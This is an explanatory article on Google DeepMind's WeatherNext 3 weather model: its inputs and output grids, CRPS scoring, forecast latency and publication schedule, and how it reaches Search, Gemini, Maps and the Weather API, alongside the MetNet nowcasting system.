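# Deployment and availability of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 3 forecasts

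## What WeatherNext 3 is and what it forecasts

WeatherNext 3 is an AI model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Google DeepMind and Google Research developed it and announced it on 3 September 2026. According to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), the model would begin supplying weather information that day to Google Search, the Gemini app (Google's AI assistant), Google Maps, Earth Engine (a platform for geographic data) and the Weather API, a Google Maps Platform service that provides forecasts to other companies' apps and websites. Researchers, developers and businesses whose access Google has approved can also query the forecast data in BigQuery, a cloud database, analyze them as maps in Earth Engine, or download them in bulk from Google Cloud Storage.

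Google released the data a few days before the announcement. According to its *Release notes*, WeatherNext 3 launched on 31 August 2026, with data sets on all three cloud services.

### Analyses and ensembles

For decades, most weather forecasts have come from numerical weather prediction (NWP). A weather center estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations, and a supercomputer solves the equations of atmospheric physics to predict how it will change.

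Forecasters call their estimate of the present state of the atmosphere an analysis. It is a global grid with values for variables such as temperature, wind and humidity at every point and at many heights. Observations leave large gaps in this grid, so a forecasting center starts with its own previous short forecast and corrects it with new observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization whose analysis WeatherNext 3 uses, does this every six hours. According to Google Research, each round uses observations from three hours before the analysis time to three hours after it. Because an analysis comes partly from the forecasting center's model, it carries some of that model's errors. The technical paper *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) singles out precipitation and surface temperature as variables with known biases.

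Even a very good analysis is slightly wrong, and the atmosphere is chaotic. According to the Met Office's *What is an ensemble forecast?*, these small errors grow until they obscure the forecast's details, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict them. How fast the errors grow depends on the weather that day. A single forecast doesn't show how fast they will grow, so it looks just as definite when the outcome is unknowable as when it is nearly certain.

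Forecasters run a set of forecasts for the same period, called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. ECMWF produced its first ensemble forecasts in 1992. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, one of the 51 members of its physics-based ensemble starts from the best available data, and the other 50 start from slightly altered conditions and use slightly altered versions of the model. WeatherNext 3's ensemble has 64 members. If 16 of them predict more than 1 mm of rain in a town on Saturday, the forecast chance of such rain is 25%.

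### How to score an ensemble

Judging a single forecast is easy, since one can subtract what happened from what the forecast predicted. An ensemble needs a score that also takes account of its spread. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and lower is better. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, the paper behind the previous model, WeatherNext 2, define it as

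$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\right)^2\,dz$$

Here *y* is the value that occurred, say a temperature, and *F(z)* is the forecast probability that the temperature would be *z* or lower. The term with the bold 1 equals 0 for every *z* below *y* and 1 from *y* upward, which is the curve that a perfectly certain and perfectly correct forecast would have drawn. The score measures how far the actual forecast curve lies from that ideal one. For an ensemble of *N* members with values *x*₁ to *x*<sub>N</sub>, the integral comes down to simple arithmetic:

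$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i\lt j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The first term is the average error of the members. The second is the sum of the differences between members, with each pair counted once, divided by *N*².

Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22 °C, and the thermometer then reads 21 °C. The members miss by 3, 1 and 1 degrees, so the average error is 1.67. The differences between members are 2, 4 and 2, which makes 8, and dividing by 3² gives 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C. A lone forecast of 20 °C has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is just its error, 1 °C. The ensemble does better although its middle value is the same 20 °C, because it left some room for a warmer day. Two worse ensembles show what the score penalizes:

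| Members (°C), with 21 °C observed | Average error | Spread term | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 22 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 17, 18, 19 (confident and wrong) | 3.00 | 0.44 | 2.56 |
| 10, 20, 30 (too vague to be of use) | 7.00 | 4.44 | 2.56 |

Google uses CRPS to train WeatherNext 3 and to report its accuracy. The company advertises a precipitation improvement of "up to 60%" on one satellite-derived benchmark, meaning that WeatherNext 3's CRPS was up to 60% lower than the comparison model's. A "fair" version of the score estimates how an infinitely large ensemble would have done. Rasp and colleagues mostly report the plain version above, partly because it reflects the forecasts users would receive.

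### What goes into the model and what comes out

WeatherNext 3 is a neural network that learned from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours. It does not solve the equations of physics. Its training data start in 1959 and come from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather up to 2015, and from ECMWF's operational forecasting system after that.

Each run starts from two ECMWF analysis states, six hours apart, and 12 hourly satellite images. Google combines each image from several geostationary satellites, which each stay above a fixed point on the equator. The images cover 11 bands of visible and infrared light and carry information on clouds, water vapor and temperature. The network computes the next six hours, then uses its output as the starting point for the next step. A 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. At every step, the network also receives random numbers that differ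 for each ensemble member, which is the main reason the 64 forecasts diverge.

The satellite images let WeatherNext 3 start a new forecast every hour, although ECMWF produces an analysis only every six hours. For the hours in between, the model uses a short ECMWF forecast instead. For example, a run with an initialization time of 08 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) starts from the two-hour forecast that ECMWF made at 06 UTC, while its newest satellite image dates from 13 UTC. The initialization time matches the ECMWF input, not the newest image, and users receive the finished forecast some hours after that time.

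WeatherNext 3 runs every hour, but according to Google's model guide, only the four main runs of the day, at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, forecast 15 days ahead. The other 20, the interim runs, stop at 48 hours. Google therefore updates forecasts beyond 48 hours only every six hours, as before, although its *Release notes* advertise "hourly updates out to 15 days".

WeatherNext 3 still depends on NWP, although Google's announcement emphasizes raw satellite data and the drawbacks of NWP. Every run needs ECMWF's analysis, so a change to ECMWF's system changes the model's input. ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system on 12 May 2026. Rasp and colleagues trained the production model on data up to 30 June, including test data from the new system going back to January, to expose it to as much of the new input as possible.

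### Three grids

Google describes the output as a forecast at up to 5 km resolution. The "up to" matters, because only two variables come on a grid that fine. The model guide divides the output as follows:

| Grid | Variables | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05° (about 5 km) | Temperature and dew point 2 m above the ground, trained on weather stations | All |
| 0.1° (about 10 km) | Temperature and dew point at 2 m, trained on analyses; wind at 10 m and 100 m; sea-level pressure; sea surface temperature; total, high, medium and low cloud cover; total and direct solar radiation; three versions of precipitation | All |
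| 0.25° (about 25 km) | Temperature, humidity, wind, vertical motion and geopotential (a measure of the height at which a given pressure occurs) on 13 pressure levels | Main runs only |

The dew point is the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture condenses, so it serves as a measure of humidity. The model predicts surface variables hourly, but most upper-air variables only every six hours.

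Google's announcement called the overall picture "roughly five times sharper" than that of WeatherNext 2, which used a 25 km grid throughout. That figure is correct for the two station variables, where 25 smaller cells replace each old one. Wind, rain, cloud and the other surface variables are 2.5 times sharper, and the upper-air grid is unchanged. Google's developer page, *Benefits and limitations*, gives the more careful figure of 2.5 to 5 times.

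**Temperature.** The data contain two forecasts of temperature near the ground. The 10 km version imitates ECMWF's analysis. The 5 km version comes from the station head, a part of the network that Rasp and colleagues trained on thermometer readings from roughly 5,000 airport stations, about 15,000 stations in regional networks, and ships and buoys. The station head uses a place's elevation and whether it is land or sea, which lets it predict temperatures in places without a station.

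That ability matters most where stations are few, which is also where the 5 km values have the least evidence behind them. The regional networks lie mainly in Europe and North America. During development the team noticed strong biases in sparsely observed areas such as the Andes and the Himalayas, and reduced them by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from the analysis. Google presents the 5 km grid as especially valuable for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. That may well be true, but over much of that area the forecast presumably depends more on the analysis, and on what the model learned about terrain elsewhere, than on local thermometers. The elevation is also averaged over each 5 km cell, so a village at the bottom of a narrow valley gets a forecast for a higher elevation than its own.

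**Precipitation.** WeatherNext 2 had one precipitation forecast, trained on analyses. WeatherNext 3 keeps it and adds two more. One is trained on IMERG, NASA's global estimate from satellite measurements, in a version also calibrated against rain gauges. The other is trained on PARDIG, Google's own estimate. PARDIG depends on radar aboard a single satellite in low orbit, which covers only a small part of the Earth at any moment, so Google trained a separate AI model to predict the satellite's measurements from other data and used it to fill in the rest of the globe. In preliminary tests, Rasp and colleagues found that PARDIG was substantially closer than IMERG to ground radar and rain gauge measurements. They kept the IMERG version because many people use IMERG. The PARDIG version is still labelled "experimental" in the data sets.

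The three can disagree about the same hour in the same place, so a user of the raw data has to choose one.

WeatherNext 3 adds cloud cover and solar radiation, which Google aims at operators of solar farms. Wind at 100 m, roughly the height of a turbine, was already included in WeatherNext 2, according to Google's catalog entry for that data, although Google promotes it as a new feature and the *Release notes* list it among the additions. WeatherNext 3 forecasts it in more detail, with hourly values on a 10 km grid instead of a 25 km one. Rasp and colleagues also trained the model to predict direct radiation under a clear sky, but found the results much worse than expected and withheld them. Google's Earth Engine catalog still mentions clear-sky radiation among the highlights.

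The model also predicts the position, strength and size of tropical cyclones every six hours. These predictions are a separate output, and the model guide does not list them among the variables.

### Why a single member can mislead

Training uses CRPS, which scores each place and each hour separately. An individual member can therefore score well at every point and still look odd as a map or as a sequence of hours.

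Rasp and colleagues show several such oddities. Single members contain distinct hexagons, which come from the mesh the network computes on and are most severe in precipitation and the station variables. With the PARDIG version, the hexagons remain even in the average of all 64 members, though they are less visible in the median. In the 5 km temperature forecasts, a single member may be too warm or too cold over the entire globe for six hours, then jump to a different offset at the next step.

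Medians, percentiles and probabilities are largely free of this, except in Antarctica, and are enough for most applications. A user who wants one realistic hourly temperature series, for instance to simulate a city's heating demand, should not simply pick an ensemble member from the 5 km data.

### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

WeatherNext 3 is the fourth model in a line that began in November 2023 with GraphCast, which produced a single forecast on a 25 km grid in six-hour steps and, according to Google, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast in over 90% of the cases tested. GenCast followed in December 2024 with an ensemble of 50 forecasts in 12-hour steps. It used diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, in which a network starts from random noise and refines it over many passes. Google later ran the two models under the names WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen, and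 retired their forecast data sets on 29 July 2026. WeatherNext 2 needed only one pass, made forecasts eight times faster than GenCast and increased the ensemble to 64. Google's developer pages list its date as June 2025, the month of the research paper, but Google announced it publicly on 17 November 2025 in *WeatherNext 2* (2025). In August 2026 Google released the code and weights of a small version, WeatherNext 2-mini.

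WeatherNext 3 keeps the basic design of WeatherNext 2, including the random numbers that make the ensemble members differ. The largest differences are the satellite input and the hourly runs it allows, since WeatherNext 2 worked from analyses alone and started a new forecast every six hours. WeatherNext 3 also predicts hourly surface values itself. WeatherNext 2 could also produce hourly values, as Google advertised, but it needed a second network to fill in the hours between its six-hourly values, and its data set in Earth Engine had six-hour steps.

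The added detail requires more computing. Alet and colleagues report that one member of the WeatherNext 2 research model took just under a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on one of Google's TPU v5p chips. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues report 6.3 minutes on four such chips, or about 25 times as much chip time.

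## How old a forecast is when it reaches users

A WeatherNext 3 forecast is usually a little over seven hours old when Google publishes it, counted from its initialization time. The newest satellite image used in the forecast is only a little over two hours old, because satellite images reach the model faster than its other input.

### Two inputs with different delays

The satellite images are the fast input. Google builds a new global mosaic every hour from American, European and Japanese satellites. Rasp and colleagues put its latency at just under an hour, so the mosaic for 13 UTC is ready by 14 UTC. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration makes a similar hourly mosaic with a latency of two to three hours, according to its *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery*. Google opened its mosaic to outside users in November 2026 under the name SatWeave, introduced in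 Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026).

The ECMWF analysis is slow to arrive because ECMWF can finish it only after its observation window closes, three hours after the analysis time. Rasp and colleagues give the analysis's latency as five hours in their overview of the model. On ECMWF's standard delivery schedule it is 5 hours 40 minutes, though customers can arrange to receive data earlier. This difference hardly affects the forecast's age, because each run also needs a satellite image that arrives even later.

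Each analysis keeps aging until the next one replaces it. Rasp and colleagues allow six hours for an analysis to arrive, and calculate that the most recent one available is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

Real forecasts start without recent rainfall estimates because IMERG and PARDIG both arrive too late. The model instead has to infer where rain is falling from the satellite images and ECMWF's fields. During training, the team hid such rainfall inputs 90% of the time so that the model would learn to start without them.

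### Filling the hours between analyses

The newest satellite image is always five hours later than the ECMWF input, whether that input is an analysis or the short forecast that stands in for one:

| Initialization time (UTC) | ECMWF input | Newest satellite image | Image ready at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06 | 06 UTC analysis | 11 UTC | 12 UTC |
| 07 | 1-hour forecast from 06 UTC | 12 UTC | 13 UTC |
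| 08 | 2-hour forecast from 06 UTC | 13 UTC | 14 UTC |
| 09 | 3-hour forecast from 06 UTC | 14 UTC | 15 UTC |
| 10 | 4-hour forecast from 06 UTC | 15 UTC | 16 UTC |
| 11 | 5-hour forecast from 06 UTC | 16 UTC | 17 UTC |
| 12 | 12 UTC analysis | 17 UTC | 18 UTC |

The ECMWF input to the 11 UTC run uses the same observations as the input to the 06 UTC run, with ECMWF's physics-based model forecasting the five hours in between. Only the satellite images add new observations between one analysis and the next.

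A forecast that starts at 09 UTC can contain images from 14 UTC because the model's first step covers the six hours from 09 to 15 UTC, and the model already has images of the clouds for most of that period. If ECMWF's forecast put a band of storms in the wrong place, the images can give the model the band's actual position. Those six hours are over by the time anyone receives the forecast, so the first step mostly brings the model up to date.

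Rasp and colleagues found that for some variables WeatherNext 3 did no better than WeatherNext 2 at a lead time of 6 hours, and occasionally 12. The delay in delivering forecasts makes this weakness less serious. They point out that nobody uses a 6-hour forecast from a global system in practice, because the weather it describes has already happened by the time it arrives.

### One forecast on the clock

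Rasp and colleagues work through the case of someone who needs a forecast at 16 UTC. They assume a total latency of seven hours: six until the inputs are complete, and up to one for running the model and distributing the result. The newest forecast is then the one with an initialization time of 09 UTC. Its history looks like this, with Google's publication targets added at the end:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
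|---|---|
| 06:00 | Nominal time of the ECMWF analysis behind the run |
| 09:00 | ECMWF's observation window for that analysis closes; this is also the run's initialization time |
| 11:00–11:40 | The analysis becomes available outside ECMWF |
| 14:00 | Time of the newest satellite image in the run |
| About 15:00 | The image is ready and the model can start |
| 16:00 | The forecast is available, on the paper's assumption |
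| 16:10 | Google's target for Cloud Storage |
| 16:25 | Google's target for BigQuery and Earth Engine |

At 16 UTC, this forecast is seven hours old, counted from its initialization time, and its newest image is two hours old. A user who checks then whether it will rain at 18 UTC, two hours later, is reading a prediction for nine hours after initialization.

Which age matters more probably depends on the variable. A forecast of showers benefits directly from recent images of the clouds. Satellite images don't show surface pressure, so for that the model presumably depends more on the ECMWF state, whose last observations date from 09 UTC. The test scores are consistent with this. Rasp and colleagues found particularly large improvements over WeatherNext 2 in humidity at middle and upper levels, which they take as a hint that the images help.

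Rasp and colleagues count lead time from initialization in nearly all their tests, so the model's accuracy figures from those tests don't account for this delay. A forecast scored at a lead time of 24 hours reaches users about 17 hours before the time it predicts.

They handle the delay differently for tropical cyclones, taking the forecast from the previous six-hourly cycle and correcting it with the storm data forecasters have at the time. The resulting scores are closer to what a hurricane forecaster would experience.

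### The publication schedule

Google publishes target times for each of its three cloud services. Counted from initialization time, they are:

| Forecast | Reaches | Cloud Storage | BigQuery and Earth Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3, main runs (00, 06, 12, 18 UTC) | 15 days | 7 h 45 min | 8 h 10 min |
| WeatherNext 3, interim runs (all other hours) | 48 hours | 7 h 10 min | 7 h 25 min |
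| WeatherNext 2 (00, 06, 12, 18 UTC) | 15 days | 6 h 50 min | 7 h 30 min |

The main run of 00 UTC, for example, should reach Cloud Storage at 07:45 UTC and the other two services at 08:10. Google has not changed the times for either model since the September version of its schedule. These times are targets, and Google expects actual delivery to vary by about 15 minutes either way. Late satellite data or a late analysis can occasionally delay a forecast by an hour or more, and Google asks users to email when one is over an hour late.

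About six hours of the seven-hour delay pass before the last satellite image is ready. Almost none of the delay is computing time, because a single ensemble member takes about six minutes and members can run in parallel. The main runs take 35 minutes longer to reach Cloud Storage than the interim runs, presumably because they need 60 steps instead of 8 and include the upper-air data.

Because of this difference, the hourly updates do not always arrive an hour apart. On Cloud Storage, the 05 UTC run should arrive at 12:10 and the 06 UTC main run at 13:45, more than an hour and a half later. The 07 UTC run should follow 25 minutes after that. In BigQuery, the gap between the 06 and 07 UTC runs is 15 minutes, about as much as delivery times normally vary, so the two may appear almost together.

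The hours that pass before publication also shorten the useful part of a forecast. An interim run ends 48 hours after initialization, which leaves just under 41 hours when it reaches Cloud Storage. Someone who downloads Monday's 09 UTC run that afternoon has hourly values up to 09 UTC on Wednesday. For Thursday they need the main run from 06 UTC, and a chart of the whole week has to combine the two runs, which may not agree where they meet.

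According to Google's model guide, users who need upper-air data or the model's own six-hour totals of rain or solar radiation also depend on the main runs. For them, WeatherNext 3 still updates four times a day.

WeatherNext 2 forecasts arrive 55 minutes earlier than those from WeatherNext 3 on Cloud Storage and 40 minutes earlier on the other two services, because the older model doesn't have to wait for satellite images and needs far less computing. At 07:00 UTC, an energy trader looking at the coming week can already have the midnight run of WeatherNext 2 from Cloud Storage, while the newest 15-day forecast from WeatherNext 3 is still the one from 18:00 UTC the evening before.

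A wait of less than an hour seems worthwhile for the better model. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's medium-range upper-air forecasts are as accurate as WeatherNext 2's were at lead times about six hours shorter. The trader at 07:00 is the exception, because the WeatherNext 3 run available then started six hours earlier than the WeatherNext 2 run, which cancels the gain.

WeatherNext 3 forecasts reach users no sooner than ECMWF's. ECMWF starts delivering its physics-based ensemble 6 hours 40 minutes after initialization and delivers day 15 after 7 hours 40 minutes, five minutes before a WeatherNext 3 main run is due on Cloud Storage. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, follows the same timetable. Google's advantage is that it issues more long forecasts, because both ECMWF ensembles extend to 15 days only in the 00 and 12 UTC runs and stop at day 6 in the other two.

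### How much the hourly runs gain

On the paper's assumption of a seven-hour latency, the benefit of hourly starts is easy to work out. It depends on the time of day at which someone needs a forecast:

| Decision time (UTC) | Newest run with hourly starts | Newest run with six-hourly starts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 06 | 06 | 0 hours |
| 14 | 07 | 06 | 1 hour |
| 15 | 08 | 06 | 2 hours |
| 16 | 09 | 06 | 3 hours |
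| 17 | 10 | 06 | 4 hours |
| 18 | 11 | 06 | 5 hours |

At 19 UTC the 12 UTC run is available in both cases, and the pattern begins again. If decisions fall evenly on whole hours, the average gain is

$$\frac{0+1+2+3+4+5}{6}=2.5\ \text{hours}$$

The published schedule shifts this pattern slightly. At 16:00 the 09 UTC run is not due for another ten minutes, so the latest run available to users of the public data is the 08 UTC run, and the gain is two hours instead of three. The average gain over whole hours stays at 2.5. For someone who checks Cloud Storage at random moments, the average gain is almost exactly three hours, because the interim runs arrive sooner after their initialization times than the main runs do.

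Every run between two analyses relies on the same ECMWF observations, so the 11 UTC run may not improve on the 06 UTC run. Rasp and colleagues tested this for precipitation by comparing the hourly runs with the same model restricted to starts at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. They counted lead time from the moment a forecast would be available, again assuming a latency of seven hours, and scored the PARDIG version of the hourly rainfall forecasts against IMERG using CRPS.

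The hourly runs did better than the six-hourly version, mainly at short lead times, and the gain was equivalent to two to three hours of lead time. For example, an hourly run's forecast of rain eight hours ahead was about as good as the six-hourly version's forecast for five or six hours ahead.

That is close to the full 2.5 hours. The satellite images are the only source of newer observations in the interim runs, and for rain they seem to provide most of what a fresh analysis would have.

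The experiment covers only precipitation, and there is no equivalent result for temperature or wind, where the images may help less. The model was trained partly on IMERG, but both versions share that advantage, so it should not distort the comparison much. The gain matters most for predicting a thunderstorm this evening and very little for predicting next weekend's weather, which the interim runs don't cover.

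### "Live" data and the "six-hour data lag"

In its announcement, Google calls the satellite input "live" and contrasts it with NWP models, which it says "carry a six-hour data lag". Together, these phrases suggest that users get a fresher forecast than they do, though neither phrase is quite wrong.

When an interim run reaches Cloud Storage, its newest satellite image is 2 hours 10 minutes old. Even if everything arrives on time, that image can be as much as 3 hours 45 minutes old before a newer run replaces the forecast, and a little over four hours old in BigQuery and Earth Engine. "Live" is a reasonable word for the satellite feed, which brings in a new mosaic every hour about an hour after the images were taken, but not for the forecast. The announcement also says that each forecast uses "the most recent satellite observations available", which is accurate when the run starts.

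The six-hour lag is roughly right if measured from the nominal time of ECMWF's analysis to its arrival. The lag is closer to three hours if measured from the last observations in the analysis. Both figures grow by six hours by the time the next analysis arrives.

Delays vary too much among NWP models for six hours to describe them all. *When Forecasts are Issued and Available*, by the river-flow forecasting company Upstream Tech, lists typical delays for the weather models the company uses: about 7.5 hours for ECMWF, 5.25 hours for the main US global model, and only 1.5 hours for HRRR, a US regional model that also starts every hour. For a storm expected in Kansas in the next few hours, a conventional forecast can therefore be much more recent than anything from WeatherNext 3. The satellite images are a bigger step forward in most of the world, which has no such regional model.

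The lag also applies to WeatherNext 3, which cannot run without ECMWF's analysis. By the measure Google applies to NWP, WeatherNext 3 forecasts are more than seven hours old when they arrive. The announcement says the lag can cause biases in rain and surface temperature, but Rasp and colleagues treat lag and bias as separate problems. A biased analysis is wrong even about the earlier moment it describes. Newer images help with the lag, and training on weather stations and satellite-based rainfall helps with the biases.

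### Google's own products

The schedule covers only the public data sets. Google has not published the delay for Search, the Gemini app, Maps or the Weather API. The announcement does not give one. Google's *Weather API release notes*, whose latest entry is from 10 November 2026, mention neither WeatherNext 3 nor the age of the forecasts.

The delay could be shorter than in the public data, since Google doesn't need to wait for its own cloud services to load the files. It could also be longer if the company processes the forecasts further before showing them. The newest satellite image in any run is already about an hour old when the model starts, which sets a minimum. Users of the raw data can check a forecast's age because every record in BigQuery includes its initialization time and lead time, according to Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on BigQuery*.

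## Google Search, Gemini, Maps and the Weather API

Most people who use WeatherNext 3 do so through Google Search, the Gemini app or Google Maps. They see a forecast that Google combines from several models and other sources, not WeatherNext 3's own data. Google sells the same kind of forecast to other companies through the Weather API. Google has not disclosed how much WeatherNext 3 contributes to these forecasts.

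### The rollout since September

On 3 September 2026, Google wrote that WeatherNext 3 "will begin powering weather experiences" in these products "starting today", but in the line under the headline it described the model as "now integrated" across them. The first wording seems more accurate, because in mid-November Google DeepMind still wrote on its page for the model that WeatherNext 3 "is being integrated" into Search, Maps and Gemini.

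That is weak evidence of a slow rollout, since companies often leave such pages unchanged for months. But Google has published no later notice that the work is finished, and no dates for individual products. It was more definite about the previous model. In November 2025, Google announced that it had already upgraded most of its weather products with WeatherNext 2:

| Product | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 |
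|---|---|---|
| Search | In use by 17 November 2025 | Rollout began 3 September 2026; still "being integrated" in mid-November |
| Gemini app | In use by 17 November 2025 | As for Search |
| Google Maps | Due in the weeks after 17 November 2025 | As for Search |
| Weather API | In use by 17 November 2025 | Rollout began 3 September 2026; on Google's list of models on 5 December |
| Pixel Weather | In use by 17 November 2025 | Not announced |

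Of these products, the Weather API is the most clearly confirmed to use WeatherNext 3. The model is part of the AI technology behind the API's forecasts, according to Google Maps Platform's *Deliver AI-powered weather forecasts*, the API's product page as of 5 December 2026.

**Search** probably reaches the most people, partly because it now serves as the weather app on many phones. In February 2026, Android Authority's *Android's Weather 'app' is going away, and what's left behind is disappointing* reported that Google was replacing Android's full-screen weather display with ordinary search results. Google's Pixel phones kept a separate app.

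Google has given the least detail about **Gemini and Maps**. The September announcement describes no change in what either one displays, so better forecasts are the only difference a user could look for.

Google named **Pixel Weather**, the app on Pixel phones, when it introduced WeatherNext 2, but the September list does not include it. The app may well use the new model anyway, though Google has not confirmed this. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google had built WeatherNext into "the core forecasting system that powers all of Google's weather features". If the app still draws on that system, it would receive a new model without a separate announcement.

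The Pixel Weather app doesn't show which model produced its forecast. Since an update in August 2026, it has always shown when it last updated the forecast, according to Android Authority's *Pixel Weather gets a fresh look and a handy new forecast detail* (2026). Users can't work out the forecast's real age from that time, because they would need the model's initialization time.

### What the Weather API delivers

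A developer sends the Weather API a location and receives current conditions, an hourly forecast or a daily forecast for up to 10 days. The API also supplies weather alerts and recent hourly history. Because its forecasts stop at 10 days, it omits the last five days of WeatherNext 3's forecast.

Google Maps Platform describes the result as a blend of AI models, including WeatherNext, and traditional systems such as numerical weather prediction (NWP). It also uses data from what it calls official sources. Google explains in *General information*, a Q&A page for developers, why it doesn't just report measurements from weather stations. It may be pouring at a station and only drizzling a few miles away, and many stations report just once or twice an hour. Google uses models to estimate conditions between stations and between reports.

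Even the "current conditions" are therefore partly a forecast. Their chance and amount of rain always come from Google's latest forecast rather than from a rain gauge. The hourly history is also mostly model output.

Google defines the Weather API's rain amount as the amount to expect if it rains at all. If the API gives a 25% chance of rain and an amount of 4 mm, the expected rainfall averaged over all outcomes is 1 mm. A developer who adds up the hourly amounts without weighting them by their probabilities will therefore predict too much rain.

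Google refreshes current conditions every 15 minutes and the hourly and daily forecasts every 30 minutes. Most of these refreshes cannot be due to new WeatherNext 3 forecasts. Only the model's six-hourly main runs extend beyond 48 hours, so the API refreshes its forecasts for later days about 12 times for each new WeatherNext 3 forecast. Any changes to those forecasts between main runs must come from other inputs or from Google's processing.

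Developers can test the Weather API with a free key and no credit card, but they need a billing account to use it in a product. Google Maps Platform offers some free calls each month and sells fixed-price monthly subscriptions. The default limit is 6,000 queries a minute. Google does not offer the API's data in bulk.

**Regional limits.** The API covers every country except Japan, Korea and what Google calls prohibited territories. At launch it also left out remote places such as the open ocean, deserts and mountain tops. A query for an unsupported location returns an error. The limit on remote places may be out of date, because on the same page Google still describes the WeatherNext models as GraphCast and GenCast, which it has since replaced. If the limit still applies, operators of desert solar farms, to whom Google promotes WeatherNext 3, need to use the raw data instead of the API.

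### What the blend hides

Google has not disclosed how much weight WeatherNext 3 has in the blend. The weight could vary by weather variable, forecast range or location. Google describes the rollout as global but has not published a list of countries. It also doesn't state which model produced a given forecast.

Someone outside Google could compare the Weather API's forecasts with the raw WeatherNext 3 data for the same place and hour. A close match over many days would suggest that the API's forecasts for that place come mainly from WeatherNext 3. A mismatch would not rule out that the API uses the model, because Google may have combined it with other models or adjusted the output to local measurements.

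The blend also makes it hard to say how much forecasts improved for users in September. Google advertises an improvement of up to 50% in rain forecasts, which its developer page presents as a comparison between WeatherNext 3 and NWP. In August, Search already used a blend that included WeatherNext 2, so its users probably saw a smaller improvement. Google also publishes an accuracy comparison for the blended forecast, but it covers August 2024 to July 2025, before the blend included WeatherNext 2 or WeatherNext 3.

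### Why the next few hours need a different model

WeatherNext 3 is poorly suited to nowcasting, which means forecasting the next few hours. Its public forecasts are over seven hours old when they arrive, and they show rain in hourly steps. A shower or thunderstorm can form and disappear in under 30 minutes (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025, *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting*).

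ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, HRES, takes about six hours to arrive, so a user who wants to know about rain one hour from now has to rely on its prediction for hour seven. HRRR, a US regional model, is much faster but covers only the contiguous United States.

A forecaster with a dense network of weather radars can see where rain is falling and predict where it will move. Most of the world has no such network. According to the news site Today Africa, North America has 291 weather radars and Africa has 37.

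Google's answer is MetNet, a separate family of AI models. The version that Agrawal and colleagues describe, Global MetNet, works mainly from satellite images:

1. It takes three global satellite mosaics, made 30 minutes apart. The newest is about an hour old.
2. It adds the latest available HRES data, which describe the larger weather pattern.
3. For each square of about 5 km and each 15-minute step over the next 12 hours, it calculates the probability of different rates of rainfall.
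4. Google converts these probabilities into a definite forecast, such as "heavy rain here at 15:30", using thresholds that worked best on past data.

The model takes less than a minute to run. It learned what rain looks like from above mainly from the measurements of a radar satellite, which PARDIG is also based on. The satellite passes over a given place only about every two and a half days, which is too infrequent for live input but doesn't matter for training.

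Agrawal and colleagues tested the model on a year of weather, from June 2023 to May 2024, and allowed for the time each forecast takes to arrive. Their main measure was the critical success index:

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}+\text{false alarms}}$$

If a model predicts rain in ten squares, is right about six of them and misses rain in two others, it scores 6/(6 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1. Correctly predicting dry weather doesn't raise the score, so a model can't do well just by forecasting dry weather in a desert.

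For drizzle in the first hour, Global MetNet scored about 0.18 higher than HRES worldwide. It outscored HRES at every lead time up to 12 hours and every rainfall rate tested. It also beat HRRR when measured against ground radar in the United States, which is more impressive because HRRR is fast and specialized. HRRR did better on a very coarse measure of whether rain fell anywhere within an area about 100 km across.

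Global MetNet's main weakness is that it predicts too much heavy rain. When Cyclone Remal approached the Bay of Bengal coast in May 2024, HRES badly underestimated the rainfall. Global MetNet predicted the intense rain but also predicted rain in the gaps between the cyclone's rain bands. The team considers overprediction the safer error for a warning, though it could lead someone to close a market unnecessarily.

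### Where Google uses the nowcast

Agrawal and colleagues report that Global MetNet already serves millions of people on Google Search. On a phone, the weather box shows when rain should start and stop. 9to5Google recorded an early example in 2023: "Light to moderate rain from 9:30 AM continuing beyond 3:00 PM."

MetNet also supplies the Weather API's current conditions and its rain forecasts for the next 12 hours, according to Google Maps Platform's *Hyperlocal weather just got smarter*. The API's finest forecast step is an hour, so developers get less detail than Search users do. Pixel Weather's rain map uses Google's nowcasts and shows the next six hours. When the app came out, PhoneArena listed the map's coverage as the US, the UK and most of Europe. Google has not specified whether Gemini and Maps show nowcasts.

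Coverage has grown in stages. In 2023, Google Research's *MetNet-3* described a service for the contiguous United States and parts of Europe. Brempong (2025), in *New AI-powered weather forecasts are coming to people across Africa*, announced the African launch on Search in March 2025. By April, according to a copy of Google's help page, the service also covered Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and Japan, but only "certain locations in Africa".

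The Japanese company Weathernews provides the nowcast in Japan, using technology it developed with Google, according to *How Google forecasts Weather and Air Quality Data*, a blogger's summary of Google's explanation. Since the Weather API excludes Japan, it is unclear whether Search users there get WeatherNext 3 forecasts.

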